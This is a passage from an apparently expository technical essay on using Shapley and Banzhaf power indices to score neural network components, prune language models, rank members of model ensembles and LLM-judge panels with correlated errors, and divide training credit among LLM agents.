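The Banzhaf values are the same as the Shapley values. In both networks, removing P alone measures less than a third of its contribution, and the indices include part of the rest. Q's score shows which kind of compensation occurred, since it is positive for a backup and negative for a brake. P's score does not, and neither does the interaction index, which is −0.7 in both networks. As with identical parts, a positive index together with a leave-one-out score near zero suggests a backup.

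### Networks that nobody runs

Detecting backups with an index requires testing networks with several parts missing, and most such networks barely work. Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random ruined it, which allowed them to skip more than 90 per cent of the filters in each order of removal. Nearly all of a filter's score therefore comes from networks that still have at least nine tenths of the filters, usually including any particular backup.

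Suppose the network works perfectly until it has lost a tenth of its filters and then fails completely. An indispensable filter contributes to every working network, so its Shapley value is 0.1. If two filters can replace each other, each contributes only when the other has already gone. On average, the other has gone in one working network in 20, so each filter's Shapley value is 0.005. If the two were the only players, each would have a value of 1/2. The index still ranks the pair above useless filters, but the difference is small enough for estimation error to hide it.

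The Banzhaf value would be even less useful here. If each of the 17,216 filters is kept with probability one half, between 8,300 and 8,900 almost always remain. No network with that few filters would work, so every filter would have a Banzhaf value close to zero.

In *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks*, Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues (2023) avoid this by keeping each of the other neurons with a probability d that need not be one half. They choose d by removing random neurons at different rates and finding the rate at which the network's output varies most. The resulting index is still a semivalue. They report that their pruning method balanced size and accuracy better than existing methods, mostly on small classifiers.

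A higher d also separates backups from parts that need each other, which the Shapley and Banzhaf values cannot do. The table shows the score of each part in a pair.

| Chance of keeping the other part | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Banzhaf value) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 100% (leave-one-out score) | 0 | 1 |

The drawback is that backups become harder to detect. Choosing d means deciding how much damage is worth considering, and someone who will only run the intact model has little reason to care about a network with half its parts missing. McGrath and colleagues find the Hydra effect puzzling because it protects a model against damage that never occurs in use.

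Removing many parts at once can still be informative. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) looks for attention heads that carry information from a picture to the model's answer. Removing one head at a time had little effect on most examples, so the paper scores heads by removing 75 per cent of them at once. Fewer heads were needed to account for the model's behaviour when the removal rate was above 50 per cent. Such high rates may work because the method removes only attention heads.

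### Pruning language models

Pruning permanently removes parts of a model to make it smaller, so it tests whether a score can identify parts that the model can lose together. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) treated the 32 layers of the language model LLaMA-2-7B as players. They tested 8,000 reduced models that kept 18, 21, 24, 27 or 30 layers, then trained a small network to predict the performance of other combinations and used its predictions to estimate each layer's average contribution. They call the result an approximate Shapley value, but it is closer to a different semivalue because it leaves out small coalitions.

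The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Shortened-LLaMA and SLEB are earlier pruning methods. The last three rows use Ding and colleagues' method with different samples of reduced models.

| How the layers were chosen | 3 removed | 6 removed | 9 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of scores for single layers (Shortened-LLaMA) | 16.7 | 36.4 | 82.0 | 304.5 |
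| New scores after each removal (SLEB) | 14.2 | 19.5 | 27.5 | 58.1 |
| Samples with 18 to 30 layers | 14.7 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 38.1 |
| Samples with 10, 12, 14, 16 or 30 layers | 15.5 | 21.5 | 32.2 | 74.4 |
| Samples drawn fully at random | 16.4 | 29.7 | 60.0 | 115.6 |

Shortened-LLaMA shows what can happen when a method ignores backups. The nine layers it ranked least important were consecutive, from 21 to 29. The model could do without any one of them, but not all nine at once. Ding and colleagues' method chose nine layers spread between 10 and 27.

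Two interchangeable layers get the same score, so a single ranking can't show that one of them must be kept but either will do. SLEB avoids most of this problem without an index. After it removes one of the two layers, it scores the remaining layers again, and the new scores show that the other has become indispensable.

Ding and colleagues' method did better than SLEB at removing six or more layers from this model, but its advantage was less clear elsewhere. With nine layers removed, the model averaged 46.9 per cent accuracy on nine language tasks using their method and 45.4 per cent using SLEB, compared with 61.9 per cent for the full model. With 12 layers removed from Llama 3, SLEB gave lower perplexity on Wikipedia text but higher perplexity on two other text collections.

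The last three rows are the best evidence that badly damaged networks distort the scores. If "fully at random" means that every combination of layers was equally likely, the last row corresponds to the Banzhaf value, and most of its samples had about half the layers. The samples in the row above had about the same average size, but a fifth of them kept 30 layers, and perplexity after nine removals was 32 instead of 60. Including even a minority of nearly intact models therefore seems to help a lot. All three versions did better than scoring each layer once by itself.

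Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, stay close to the full model in another way. To score a layer, they remove only combinations of that layer and its neighbours. With a window of five, every model they test keeps at least 27 of 32 layers, but the score misses a backup three layers away. They then prune low-scoring layers more heavily than high-scoring ones. With 70 per cent of the weights in LLaMA-7B removed, this gave a perplexity of 15.1, compared with 18.4 when every layer was pruned equally. The comparison shows that layers differ in importance, but not that a Shapley value measures this better than a leave-one-out score.

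Some pruning methods named after Shapley calculate their scores without removing any part of the network. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) scores the experts in models that, like Mixtral, use a router to choose among them. The value of a group of experts is the number of times the router chose that group, so the score reflects which experts the router chooses, not the effect of losing one. Still, when Zhang used the method to remove 40 per cent of the experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, average accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 82.9 to 81.3 per cent.

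| Method of choosing experts | Average accuracy with 40% removed |
|---|---|
| SHAPE | 81.3% |
| EASY-EP, the best rival | 79.1% |
| How often the router uses each expert | 57.3% |
| Random choice | 28.8% |

Nearly all of SHAPE's lead over EASY-EP comes from one set of science questions, on which the pruned model did nine percentage points better than the full one. On the other six tasks, SHAPE averaged 83.6 per cent and EASY-EP averaged 83.4 per cent.

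*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads by how much their attention patterns vary, again without removing any heads to calculate the scores. To save computation, it uses a version of the Shapley formula that considers only single heads and pairs. This shortcut is risky when there are several backups. If any one of three identical parts can do a job, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the shortened formula gives each 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. With four identical parts, it gives each −1/2. Pruning the lowest-scoring parts first would remove all four, leaving none to do the job.

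## What do power indices say about committees of models?

Voting theory should fit ensembles better than any other AI system, because the models in an ensemble vote, unlike the parts of a network. How well it fits depends on whether the game measures which models can change the committee's decision or which models make that decision correct.

### Two games for one committee

Suppose five models with one vote each answer yes-or-no questions by majority. In the first game, nobody knows how the models will vote. A model decides the result if the other four split evenly, which happens in 6 of their 16 combinations of votes, so every model has a Banzhaf value of 3/8. This is an ordinary vote, and everything voting theorists have proved about donations and blocs applies to it. But the Banzhaf value doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones here because, as Sarpe and colleagues point out, an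 index that ranges over all possible votes gives every voter the same score unless their weights differ.

The second game uses the models' recorded answers to questions with known solutions. One version, the game by Sarpe and colleagues from the opening section, gives a coalition a value of 1 if its majority is correct and 1/2 if it ties. This game is not monotone, so a model's score can be negative.

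Proofs that rely on monotonicity therefore no longer hold. In an ordinary vote, giving votes away never raises the donor's Banzhaf value, but in a committee of models it can. If a wrong model has two votes and a right model has one, the wrong model's Banzhaf value is −1/2. That value rises to 0 if the wrong model gives the right one a vote. This is hardly a paradox, since the wrong model does less harm with fewer votes.

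Researchers have already applied power indices to ensembles. Georgiou's *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) treats a group of classifiers as a weighted majority game and discusses their Banzhaf and Shapley indices. In 2021, Benedek Rozemberczki and Rik Sarkar proposed a game in which a coalition wins if its correct votes exceed half the size of the full ensemble. Hadjer Ykhlef and Djamel Bouchaffra's 2017 game uses only the values of single classifiers and pairs, so a classifier's Shapley value is its accuracy plus half the sum of its links to the others. A link measures how often each of two classifiers is right when the other is wrong.

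The table compares Banzhaf values in three of these games for the committee of five.

| Game | Three right: each right model | Three right: each wrong model | All five right: each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the decision | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Three correct votes needed, however many models are present | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 |
| Majority of the models present must be right | 11/32 | −9/32 | 1/16 |

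The last two games treat missing models differently. With a fixed quota, a missing model hurts a coalition as much as a wrong one, because the coalition still needs three correct votes. In the game by Sarpe and colleagues, a missing model doesn't vote, so one correct model can get the answer right alone. This is why agreement among all five models raises a correct model's score in one game and lowers it in the other.

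### How the score depends on the split

Sarpe and colleagues found a short formula for the Banzhaf value when there are two possible answers. Suppose that w of the n models are wrong, and write C(n, w) for the number of ways to choose w models from n. Then

Banzhaf value of a right model = [C(n, w) + 1] / 2ⁿ

Banzhaf value of a wrong model = −[C(n, w) − 1] / 2ⁿ

A right model adds half a point to a coalition's value in two cases. If the coalition is tied, the model's vote raises the value from 1/2 to 1, and if the right answer is one vote behind, it creates a tie and raises the value from 0 to 1/2. There are C(n, w) such coalitions in total, counting the empty one as a tie. The empty coalition is worth 0 instead of 1/2, so joining it adds another half point, which accounts for the 1 in the formula.

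If three of five models are right, C(5, 2) is 10, so each right model scores 11/32 and each wrong one scores −9/32. Their Shapley values are 7/15 and −1/5, respectively. If all five are right, C(5, 0) is 1, so each scores 2/32, or 1/16, and has a Shapley value of 1/5. Any one of the five is then enough, so they get the same scores as five identical parts that can each do a job alone.

The formula also implies that ranking models by Banzhaf value is the same as ranking them by accuracy with some questions counting more than others, although Sarpe and colleagues do not put it this way. On any question, a right model scores C(n, w)/2ⁿ⁻¹ more than a wrong one, so in a committee of five, a question that splits the models 3–2 counts twice as much as one that splits them 4–1. Suppose model Q is the only one to miss three questions, while model P misses two questions on which the committee splits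 3–2 and Q is right. If they do equally well on everything else, P is more accurate but Q has the higher Banzhaf value.

The Banzhaf weighting becomes extreme in larger committees. With 22 models, a question that splits them evenly counts about 32,000 times as much as one with a single dissenter, whereas under the Shapley value no question can count more than 22 times as much as another. So a Banzhaf ranking of a large committee depends almost entirely on questions on which the models nearly tie. One vote matters on those questions, but there may be few of them, and they may not be the ones that would divide a smaller committee.

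### Copies that vote

A redundant copy leaves its owner's total Banzhaf value unchanged, but a copied voter is not redundant because it casts its own vote. The table uses the formula to calculate scores, in 32nds, for a committee of five before and after one model enters a second time. Sarpe and colleagues do not report these results.

| Models right, out of five | A right model alone | The same model and its copy | A wrong model alone | The same model and its copy |
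|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | −4 | −14 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 | −9 | −19 |
| 2 | 11 | 21 | −9 | −14 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | −4 | −5 |

When three of five models are right, a right model and its copy together have a Banzhaf value of 1/2, up from 11/32 for the model alone. By 2-efficiency, a single model with two votes would also score 1/2. Copying raises the Shapley value too, from 7/15 for the model alone to 13/20 for the pair. Copying leaves the Banzhaf total unchanged only when all five models are right or all five are wrong, because the extra vote is redundant in the first case and every score is zero in the second.

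Entering a model twice also magnifies its errors, so the effect over a test set depends on how often the model is right when the committee is divided. If the organiser paid owners by Banzhaf value, the owner of a model that did well on those questions could earn more by entering it under two names. The owners of the other models that were right would earn less. In the 3–2 case, the value of each of those models falls from 11/32 to 1/4.

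### Computing the scores and using them

When there are two possible answers, a model's score on a question depends only on whether it was right and how many models were right in total. Scoring a whole committee therefore takes time proportional to the number of models times the number of questions, for both the Banzhaf and the Shapley value. Sarpe and colleagues tested their method on ensembles of 30 to 150 classifiers. It took less than a second even on the largest datasets, while estimates from random samples took up to hundreds or thousands of seconds.

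With more than two labels, the label with the most votes wins. If the correct label ties for first place, the value is divided by the number of tied labels. The score therefore also depends on how the wrong votes are spread. If 8 of 22 models are right and the other 14 divide evenly among seven wrong labels, the committee is right although most of its members are wrong. In a game that requires more than 11 correct votes, this would be a failure and every model would get zero.

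To count coalitions in this case, Sarpe and colleagues fix a number of votes h and build a polynomial with one factor for each wrong label:

(ways to choose fewer than h of the label's voters) + (ways to choose exactly h) × t

When the factors are multiplied out, the coefficient of tᵏ is the number of coalitions of wrong models in which exactly k labels lead with h votes each. Computing the Shapley values takes longer because it requires a second variable to track coalition size. For 150 classifiers and seven labels, the Banzhaf values took about 2 seconds and the Shapley values took 265 seconds, or 77 with an improved algorithm.

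The researchers used the scores to prune ensembles. They ranked the classifiers on one part of the data, kept the top k and measured accuracy on another part. These committees were often among the most accurate for their size, but there were exceptions. On a forest-type dataset with 150 classifiers, for example, ranking by plain accuracy worked better for intermediate values of k.

In another experiment, the voters were 22 prompts for CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Each prompt described the image differently, such as "a blurry photo of a [label]", and voted for the label that fitted best. The table shows accuracy averaged over committee sizes from 1 to 22.

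| Prompts ranked by | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-A | Oxford Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.5% | 30.2% | 86.2% |
| Banzhaf value | 64.6% | 30.3% | 86.3% |
| Shapley value | 64.6% | 30.2% | 86.2% |
| Shapley value with a fixed quota | 64.3% | 30.0% | 85.9% |

The indices did slightly better than the fixed-quota game, but they beat plain accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, and results varied by 0.4 to 0.6 points between random splits of the data. At the best committee size for each method, plain accuracy was ahead on Oxford Pets, with 87.2 per cent against 87.1. So the case for using an index to choose prompts is weak, at least on these datasets.

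The Banzhaf index ranks individual prompts differently than accuracy does. On CIFAR-100, "a cropped photo of a" was the fourth most accurate prompt, at 62.4 per cent, but ranked 15th by Banzhaf value, at −0.00003. "A photo of a … in its natural environment" ranked 18th by accuracy and sixth by Banzhaf value. Sarpe and colleagues interpret the negative score as a sign that the cropped-photo prompt harms the ensemble, but a score this close to zero, from a single split of the data, is weak evidence of harm. Shapley rankings were closer to the accuracy rankings. The cropped-photo prompt had a Shapley value of 0.0294, of which 0.0284 came from the cases where it joined first and was right by itself.

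### The assumption of independent voters

In the first game, the Banzhaf value treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each voter tossed a coin. Gelman (2003) notes in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* that this assumption is inappropriate for large elections because voters' preferences are correlated, a criticism he had developed with Jonathan Katz and Francis Tuerlinckx. If 90 per cent of a committee votes yes, for example, most members get what they want, but changing any single vote would not change the result.

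Defenders of the index reply that it describes the voting rule, not the voters. Gelman gives a version of this reply for committees, where he does use the coin-toss model. He explains that he is assuming we have no information about how people will vote, not that they vote at random.

This defence is good for a constitution, whose future voters may not have been born yet. It is weaker for a committee of models, because the committee's designer can record thousands of votes before choosing the members. Georgiou had already observed that well-trained classifiers tend to make similar predictions, and recent measurements show how similar the predictions of language models are.

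*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, even when they had neither in common. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models erred, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

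One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent voters would carry as much information. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the usual approximation is

effective number of voters = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise the equivalent number above 2.6.

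Stronger models are not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller open models were equivalent to about 3.5. Combining six leading models with five small ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but did not guarantee a more accurate committee. By majority vote, the mixed group scored 91.5 per cent on one dataset, below the three leading models' 93.3, and 71.3 per cent on a second, above their 68.0.

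Shared errors help explain why large committees often do no better than their best member. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions, and the table includes that test.

| Committee | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| 12 models, medical questions | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Kohli's nine judges, first dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% |
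| Kohli's nine judges, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli's nine judges, third dataset | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Smaller committees chosen with hindsight did somewhat better. In *From Small to Large*, the best group of four reached 89.4 per cent, at 3.1 times the cost of the best single model. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the best group of five scored 92.5 per cent, against 90.0 for the best single model. That group included Qwen-3.5-0.8B, a very small model whose errors differed from the others'. Both studies chose the best group on the same questions they used to score it, so these gains are upper limits.

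### What correlation does to the scores

Correlation between models' votes changes how often each model is decisive. Suppose three models decide by majority, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. If they vote independently, each is decisive half the time. Now suppose that A and B come from the same company and agree on four votes out of five, while C remains independent. C is decisive only when A and B disagree, so its chance of being decisive falls to 1/5, while A's and B's chances stay at 1/2.

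An index can take this into account by giving more weight to likely coalitions. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) gives each coalition a cohesion score and proposes two indices that use it. The first weights each marginal contribution in proportion to the resulting coalition's cohesion, raised to a chosen exponent. If all coalitions are equally cohesive, this is the ordinary Banzhaf value. The second keeps the Shapley value's weights for each coalition size and uses cohesion only to compare coalitions of the same size. Pitz and Ferraz designed the indices for parliaments where some parties refuse to work together, but they would suit the example too. If coalitions that separate A and B get a quarter of the cohesion of the others, and the exponent is 1, the first index gives 1/2 to A, 1/2 to B and 1/5 to C.

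In an ordinary vote, a player's score never falls when the coalitions where that player has a swing become more cohesive and nothing else changes. Pitz and Ferraz warn that the score can fall when marginal contributions are negative, as they are in the game about correct answers.

That second game needs such a repair less because it uses the models' actual answers, including their correlations. The coin tosses only decide which models are present. Shared errors and shared successes make more questions one-sided, and one-sided questions add very little to the models' Banzhaf values. In Kohli's first dataset, all nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all were wrong on 51. By the formula, a judge's Banzhaf value is 1/256 on each of the 290 and zero on each of the 51.

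If every model answers a question wrongly, every coalition is worth nothing and every model scores zero, so the scores don't show which kind of model the committee lacks. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the share of such questions limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the members' answers, including every form of voting. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, though with so few problems the 95 per cent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. Estimates based on the correlation between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent, and Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this share in general.

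To reduce shared failures, a designer needs a way to find models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used compression to measure the similarity of texts that pairs of models wrote in answer to open-ended prompts. If two texts share patterns, a program can compress them better together than separately. Tieman and Markou then measured how much more often than chance the paired models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference by itself.

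### Weight and power

Designers often give better models more weight, which doesn't always give them more power. Suppose four models have accuracies of 78, 78, 78 and 66 per cent, and each gets a weight equal to its accuracy. The total is 300, so a decision needs more than 150. Any two of the first three models have 156 and win without the fourth. Any one of them and the fourth have only 144 and lose. The fourth model holds 22 per cent of the weight but is a dummy, meaning that its vote can never change the decision.

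Voters with unequal weights can also have equal power. Kohli's nine judges had accuracies from 64.4 to 71.8 per cent on the first dataset. If these were their weights, any five judges would outweigh any four, so on a yes-or-no question the weighted vote would always match a simple majority. Kohli tested accuracy-weighted voting and a standard method for estimating judges' error rates. At best, these methods closed 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges with the same error rates would achieve.

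In some committees, the most accurate rule makes most members dummies. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time and four others 60 per cent, their errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The strong model's vote makes its answer nine times as likely as the alternative. Each weaker vote changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so all four together change them by a factor of about 5. The committee should therefore follow the strong model even when the other four disagree. Six weaker models voting together would be enough to justify overruling it, but more would be needed if they tended to make the same mistakes.

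A dummy in a weighted committee may still be worth keeping as a backup. In the committee with weights of 78, 78, 78 and 66, the fourth model never changes the result when all the others vote. If one of the heavier models is unavailable and the other two disagree, the fourth breaks the tie. The game about correct answers includes these cases. On a question that the fourth model and two of the heavier ones answer correctly, the fourth has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, although its leave-one-out score is zero.

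## Can an index divide credit or authority among AI agents?

Models in an ensemble answer the same question and a rule counts their votes, but teams of language-model agents usually divide the work. One agent might plan, others search the web or write code, and another assemble the answer. Developers want to know what each agent contributed, mainly so that they can reward useful behaviour in training. There are no votes to recount with some agents left out, so developers first have to find out what a smaller team would have produced.

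### The value of a smaller team

The most direct method is to run the task again without some of the agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a proposal from November 2025, describes this for a planner, a database agent that writes queries and an analyst that interprets the results. To value the planner and analyst without the database agent, the evaluator replays the recorded run up to the database agent's first turn. From there, a stand-in takes the database agent's turns, for instance by returning an empty table, and the other two agents write new messages. The score of the final answer is the value of the coalition of planner and analyst.

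The credit an agent receives depends on the stand-in that replaces it. A stand-in that writes nonsense and derails the run makes the agent look more valuable than it is, while one that is nearly as good as the agent makes it look almost useless. The proposal's suggested stand-in for a specialist is a weaker model of the same kind, so that credit reflects what the specialist adds to basic skill.

Exact Shapley values require a run for every coalition. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) weights three agents partly by Shapley credit, which takes seven evaluations in each period. Ten agents would need 1,023. The usual shortcut is to sample the orders in which agents could join, and the November 2025 proposal estimates that a few hundred orders are enough. But 300 orders of ten agents involve 3,000 marginal contributions, so evaluating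 every coalition is simpler for a team of this size.

Two other methods require less computation. The first removes one agent at a time, often by masking its messages in a finished run. The second uses a language model to infer from a single run which agents the result depended on.

| Method | Runs for three agents | Runs for ten agents | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every coalition | 7 | 1,023 | The stand-ins for absent agents are fair |
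| Remove one agent at a time | 4 | 11 | No agent has a backup |
| Analyse one run | 1 | 1 | A model can tell what the result depended on |

Rerunning part of a task also requires a complete record. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rerun from some point gives unbiased results if the record holds everything that affects what follows, including tool results, memory and the choice of which agent acts next. The evaluator can redraw random elements instead of restoring them, but this adds noise. The results are not guaranteed to be unbiased if the outcome depends on something the evaluator can neither restore nor redraw, such as a website that has since changed.

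Their own method keeps every agent, replaces one message with others that the same agent might have written, and finishes the run several times from each. In a two-agent team, a ranking based on four continuations per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A model trained to predict each message's value without running continuations reached only 0.29.

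Removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of the particular message it sent. Chen, Sun and colleagues prove that removal shifts the credit of every message the agent could have sent at that point by the same amount, and that more runs do not reduce this shift. Removal can therefore rank those messages correctly, but the shift varies between agents, so comparing their credits is risky.

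### Splitting a reward by Shapley value

The November 2025 proposal gives each agent its Shapley value and then divides this among the agent's messages. A judge labels a message 1 if it furthers the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it does neither. If the agent sent k messages,

credit of a message = agent's Shapley value × [1/k + λ × (label − agent's average label)]

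where λ is a positive number no greater than 1/2. Suppose that an agent has a Shapley value of 0.4 and sent four messages with labels 1, 1, 0 and −1. With λ at 1/4, the messages get 0.175, 0.175, 0.075 and −0.025, which add up to 0.4. When the team fails, there is no reward to divide, so the method looks for the first message that sent the run off course and trains the agent to prefer a better one.

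The proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments. Its claim that the agents' credits add up to the team's whole score is true only if a team made entirely of stand-ins scores zero.

The paper also claims that an agent earns almost nothing by duplicating another's work. This is true of the leave-one-out score but not of the Shapley value. Suppose a task needs the planner and the database agent, who get 1/2 each, while the analyst does nothing. If the analyst now copies the database agent's work well enough to replace it, the game becomes [3; 2, 1, 1], and the Shapley values are 2/3 for the planner and 1/6 for each of the others. The analyst has gained a sixth of the reward without improving the result.

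### SHARP

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026) trains and tests agents with a method called SHARP. A planner divides a question into subtasks for workers, which can search the web or run code. The planner and workers are all the same model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments. Each agent's reward combines the team's result, the agent's own marginal credit and a small bonus for valid tool calls.

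SHARP masks one worker's output at a time, so a worker's marginal credit is a leave-one-out score, although the paper calls it Shapley-based. The team's result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the credit can only be 1, 0 or −1.

SHARP therefore gives no marginal credit to workers that can replace each other. If two workers find the same necessary fact, masking either one leaves the answer correct, so both get zero. The planner's marginal credit is proportional to the average of the workers' positive credits, so the planner gets zero as well. All three agents still receive the reward for the correct answer, but a worker that contributed nothing would receive it too. If the task needs the planner and at least one of the two workers, the Shapley value gives the planner 2/3 of the credit and each worker 1/6.

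After training, more than 82 per cent of workers had exactly zero credit, while 12.96 per cent had positive credit and 4.40 per cent had negative credit. The paper suggests that much of the zero-credit work was redundant or neutral and calls for research into pruning it. But a worker can also get zero because the team was wrong with or without it, or because another worker found the same fact. In the second case, pruning both workers would lose the answer.

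A negative score can mislead too. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported, correctly, that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. When the report was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper classifies the worker as harmful, which by its definition means the second answer was marked correct.

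SHARP averaged 32.56 per cent on four sets of questions, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, the best competing method, which gives all agents the same reward. On one of the four, MuSiQue, adding marginal credit raised accuracy from 47.00 to 50.76 per cent. That test had only 200 questions, so the gain is seven or eight more correct answers. Calculating each worker's credit roughly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

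Some researchers want replaceable agents to score zero. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trains two agents, a Thinker that reasons about a mathematics problem and a Solver that gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's result minus the result when the Solver works alone, so the Thinker earns nothing on problems the Solver could have solved by itself. The Solver can't be scored the same way, because without it there is no answer to mark.

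Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result leaves the Thinker's average training update unchanged, provided that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. The subtraction can also make the updates less noisy. This is a good defence of using leave-one-out credit for training. If two agents are perfect backups for each other, neither can improve the team's result by changing its own behaviour, so a shared reward would not push either of them in any direction on average. But leave-one-out credit is still unsuitable for dividing a payment, because two such agents would both get nothing for necessary work.

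The results were mixed. Compared with a shared reward, the method raised accuracy on the MATH500 test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in the main experiment. On another test, AMC23, the effect ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. With a different training algorithm, one model did worse on MATH500, scoring 84.4 per cent against 87.0.

### Credit from a single run

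In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) avoid reruns by working out coalition values from the text of one run. Their method needs a marking scheme that gives points for each thing a good answer should contain.

1. For each item in the scheme that the answer satisfies, a language model traces the relevant statements back through the agents' messages.
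2. From these links, the method finds the smallest groups of agents whose work is enough to earn the item's points.
3. It treats those groups as the minimal winning coalitions of a vote, calculates the Shapley values and multiplies them by the item's points.
4. It adds up each agent's credit over all items.

In one example, a diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agent A lists the patient's symptoms and B infers the diagnosis from them, while C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the medical record. Either C alone or A and B together can therefore produce the diagnosis. C gets 6.67 points, and A and B get 1.67 each. Leave-one-out would give all three zero, because the other two can still produce the diagnosis when any one agent is removed.

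They tested the method on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question without interacting, so they could calculate exact Shapley values by scoring every combination of the agents' answers. The error in the table is the total difference from these exact values, in points.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
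| Exact Shapley value | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| Overall judgement by a language model | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Analysis of a single run | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

The new method was the most accurate of those that need little computation, but it can still fail to credit an agent whose answer could have replaced another's. In one case, two agents recognised the same skin disease, one as a strong suspicion and the other as a definite diagnosis. The marking scheme required a possible diagnosis, and the method credited only the agent that had expressed a suspicion. Under exact scoring, either agent's answer was sufficient, so they should have shared the 7 points equally.

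### Cloned agents

Leave-one-out can lose credit even when agents are not copies of each other. On one of the medical questions, the exact Shapley values for A, B and C were 3, 11 and 0, and their leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0. Jiang and colleagues present this as a failure without redundancy. But if C added nothing to any coalition, these scores imply that B could have earned all 14 points alone, including 6 that A could also have earned. Leave-one-out credits neither agent with those 6 points, which the Shapley value divides between them.

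If three agents give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, the Shapley value gives each agent 14/3 points and leave-one-out gives each 0, as both methods would for any three identical parts.

In a broader test, the researchers assumed every agent had an identical clone and added up the credit for each role. Because removing any agent left its clone to do the same work, the rank correlation of leave-one-out with the exact credits fell from 0.575 to 0.000, and its error rose from 15.08 to 21.18. In a version with four roles, the correlation fell from 0.443 to 0.000 and the error rose from 14.43 to 17.00.

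The Shapley value splits a role's credit equally between the two clones. Jiang and colleagues report identical figures for their own method with and without clones, so the comparison is not separate evidence that the method can recognise clones in a real run.

The formulas also imply that duplicating every role leaves each role's total Shapley value unchanged. Only the first of two clones to join can contribute, and the roles still make their first appearances in random order. The Banzhaf totals can change, because each role now has two chances of being present in a random coalition. The table gives role A's total credit before and after the duplication.

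| What the job needs | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, unchanged | 1, unchanged | 1 to 0 |
| Both A and B | 1/2, unchanged | 1/2 to 3/4 | 1 to 0 |
| Either A or B | 1/2, unchanged | 1/2 to 1/4 | 0, unchanged |

The Shapley totals stay the same only if every role gets the same number of clones. If the owner of one of the three identical agents adds a clone, that owner's credit rises from 14/3 to 7 of the 14 points. This 50 per cent gain matches Burnat and Davidson's formula for data providers, where a provider that appears under k names among n providers multiplies its Shapley credit by nk/(n + k − 1). As with copied data, the Banzhaf value would not reward the first extra clone.

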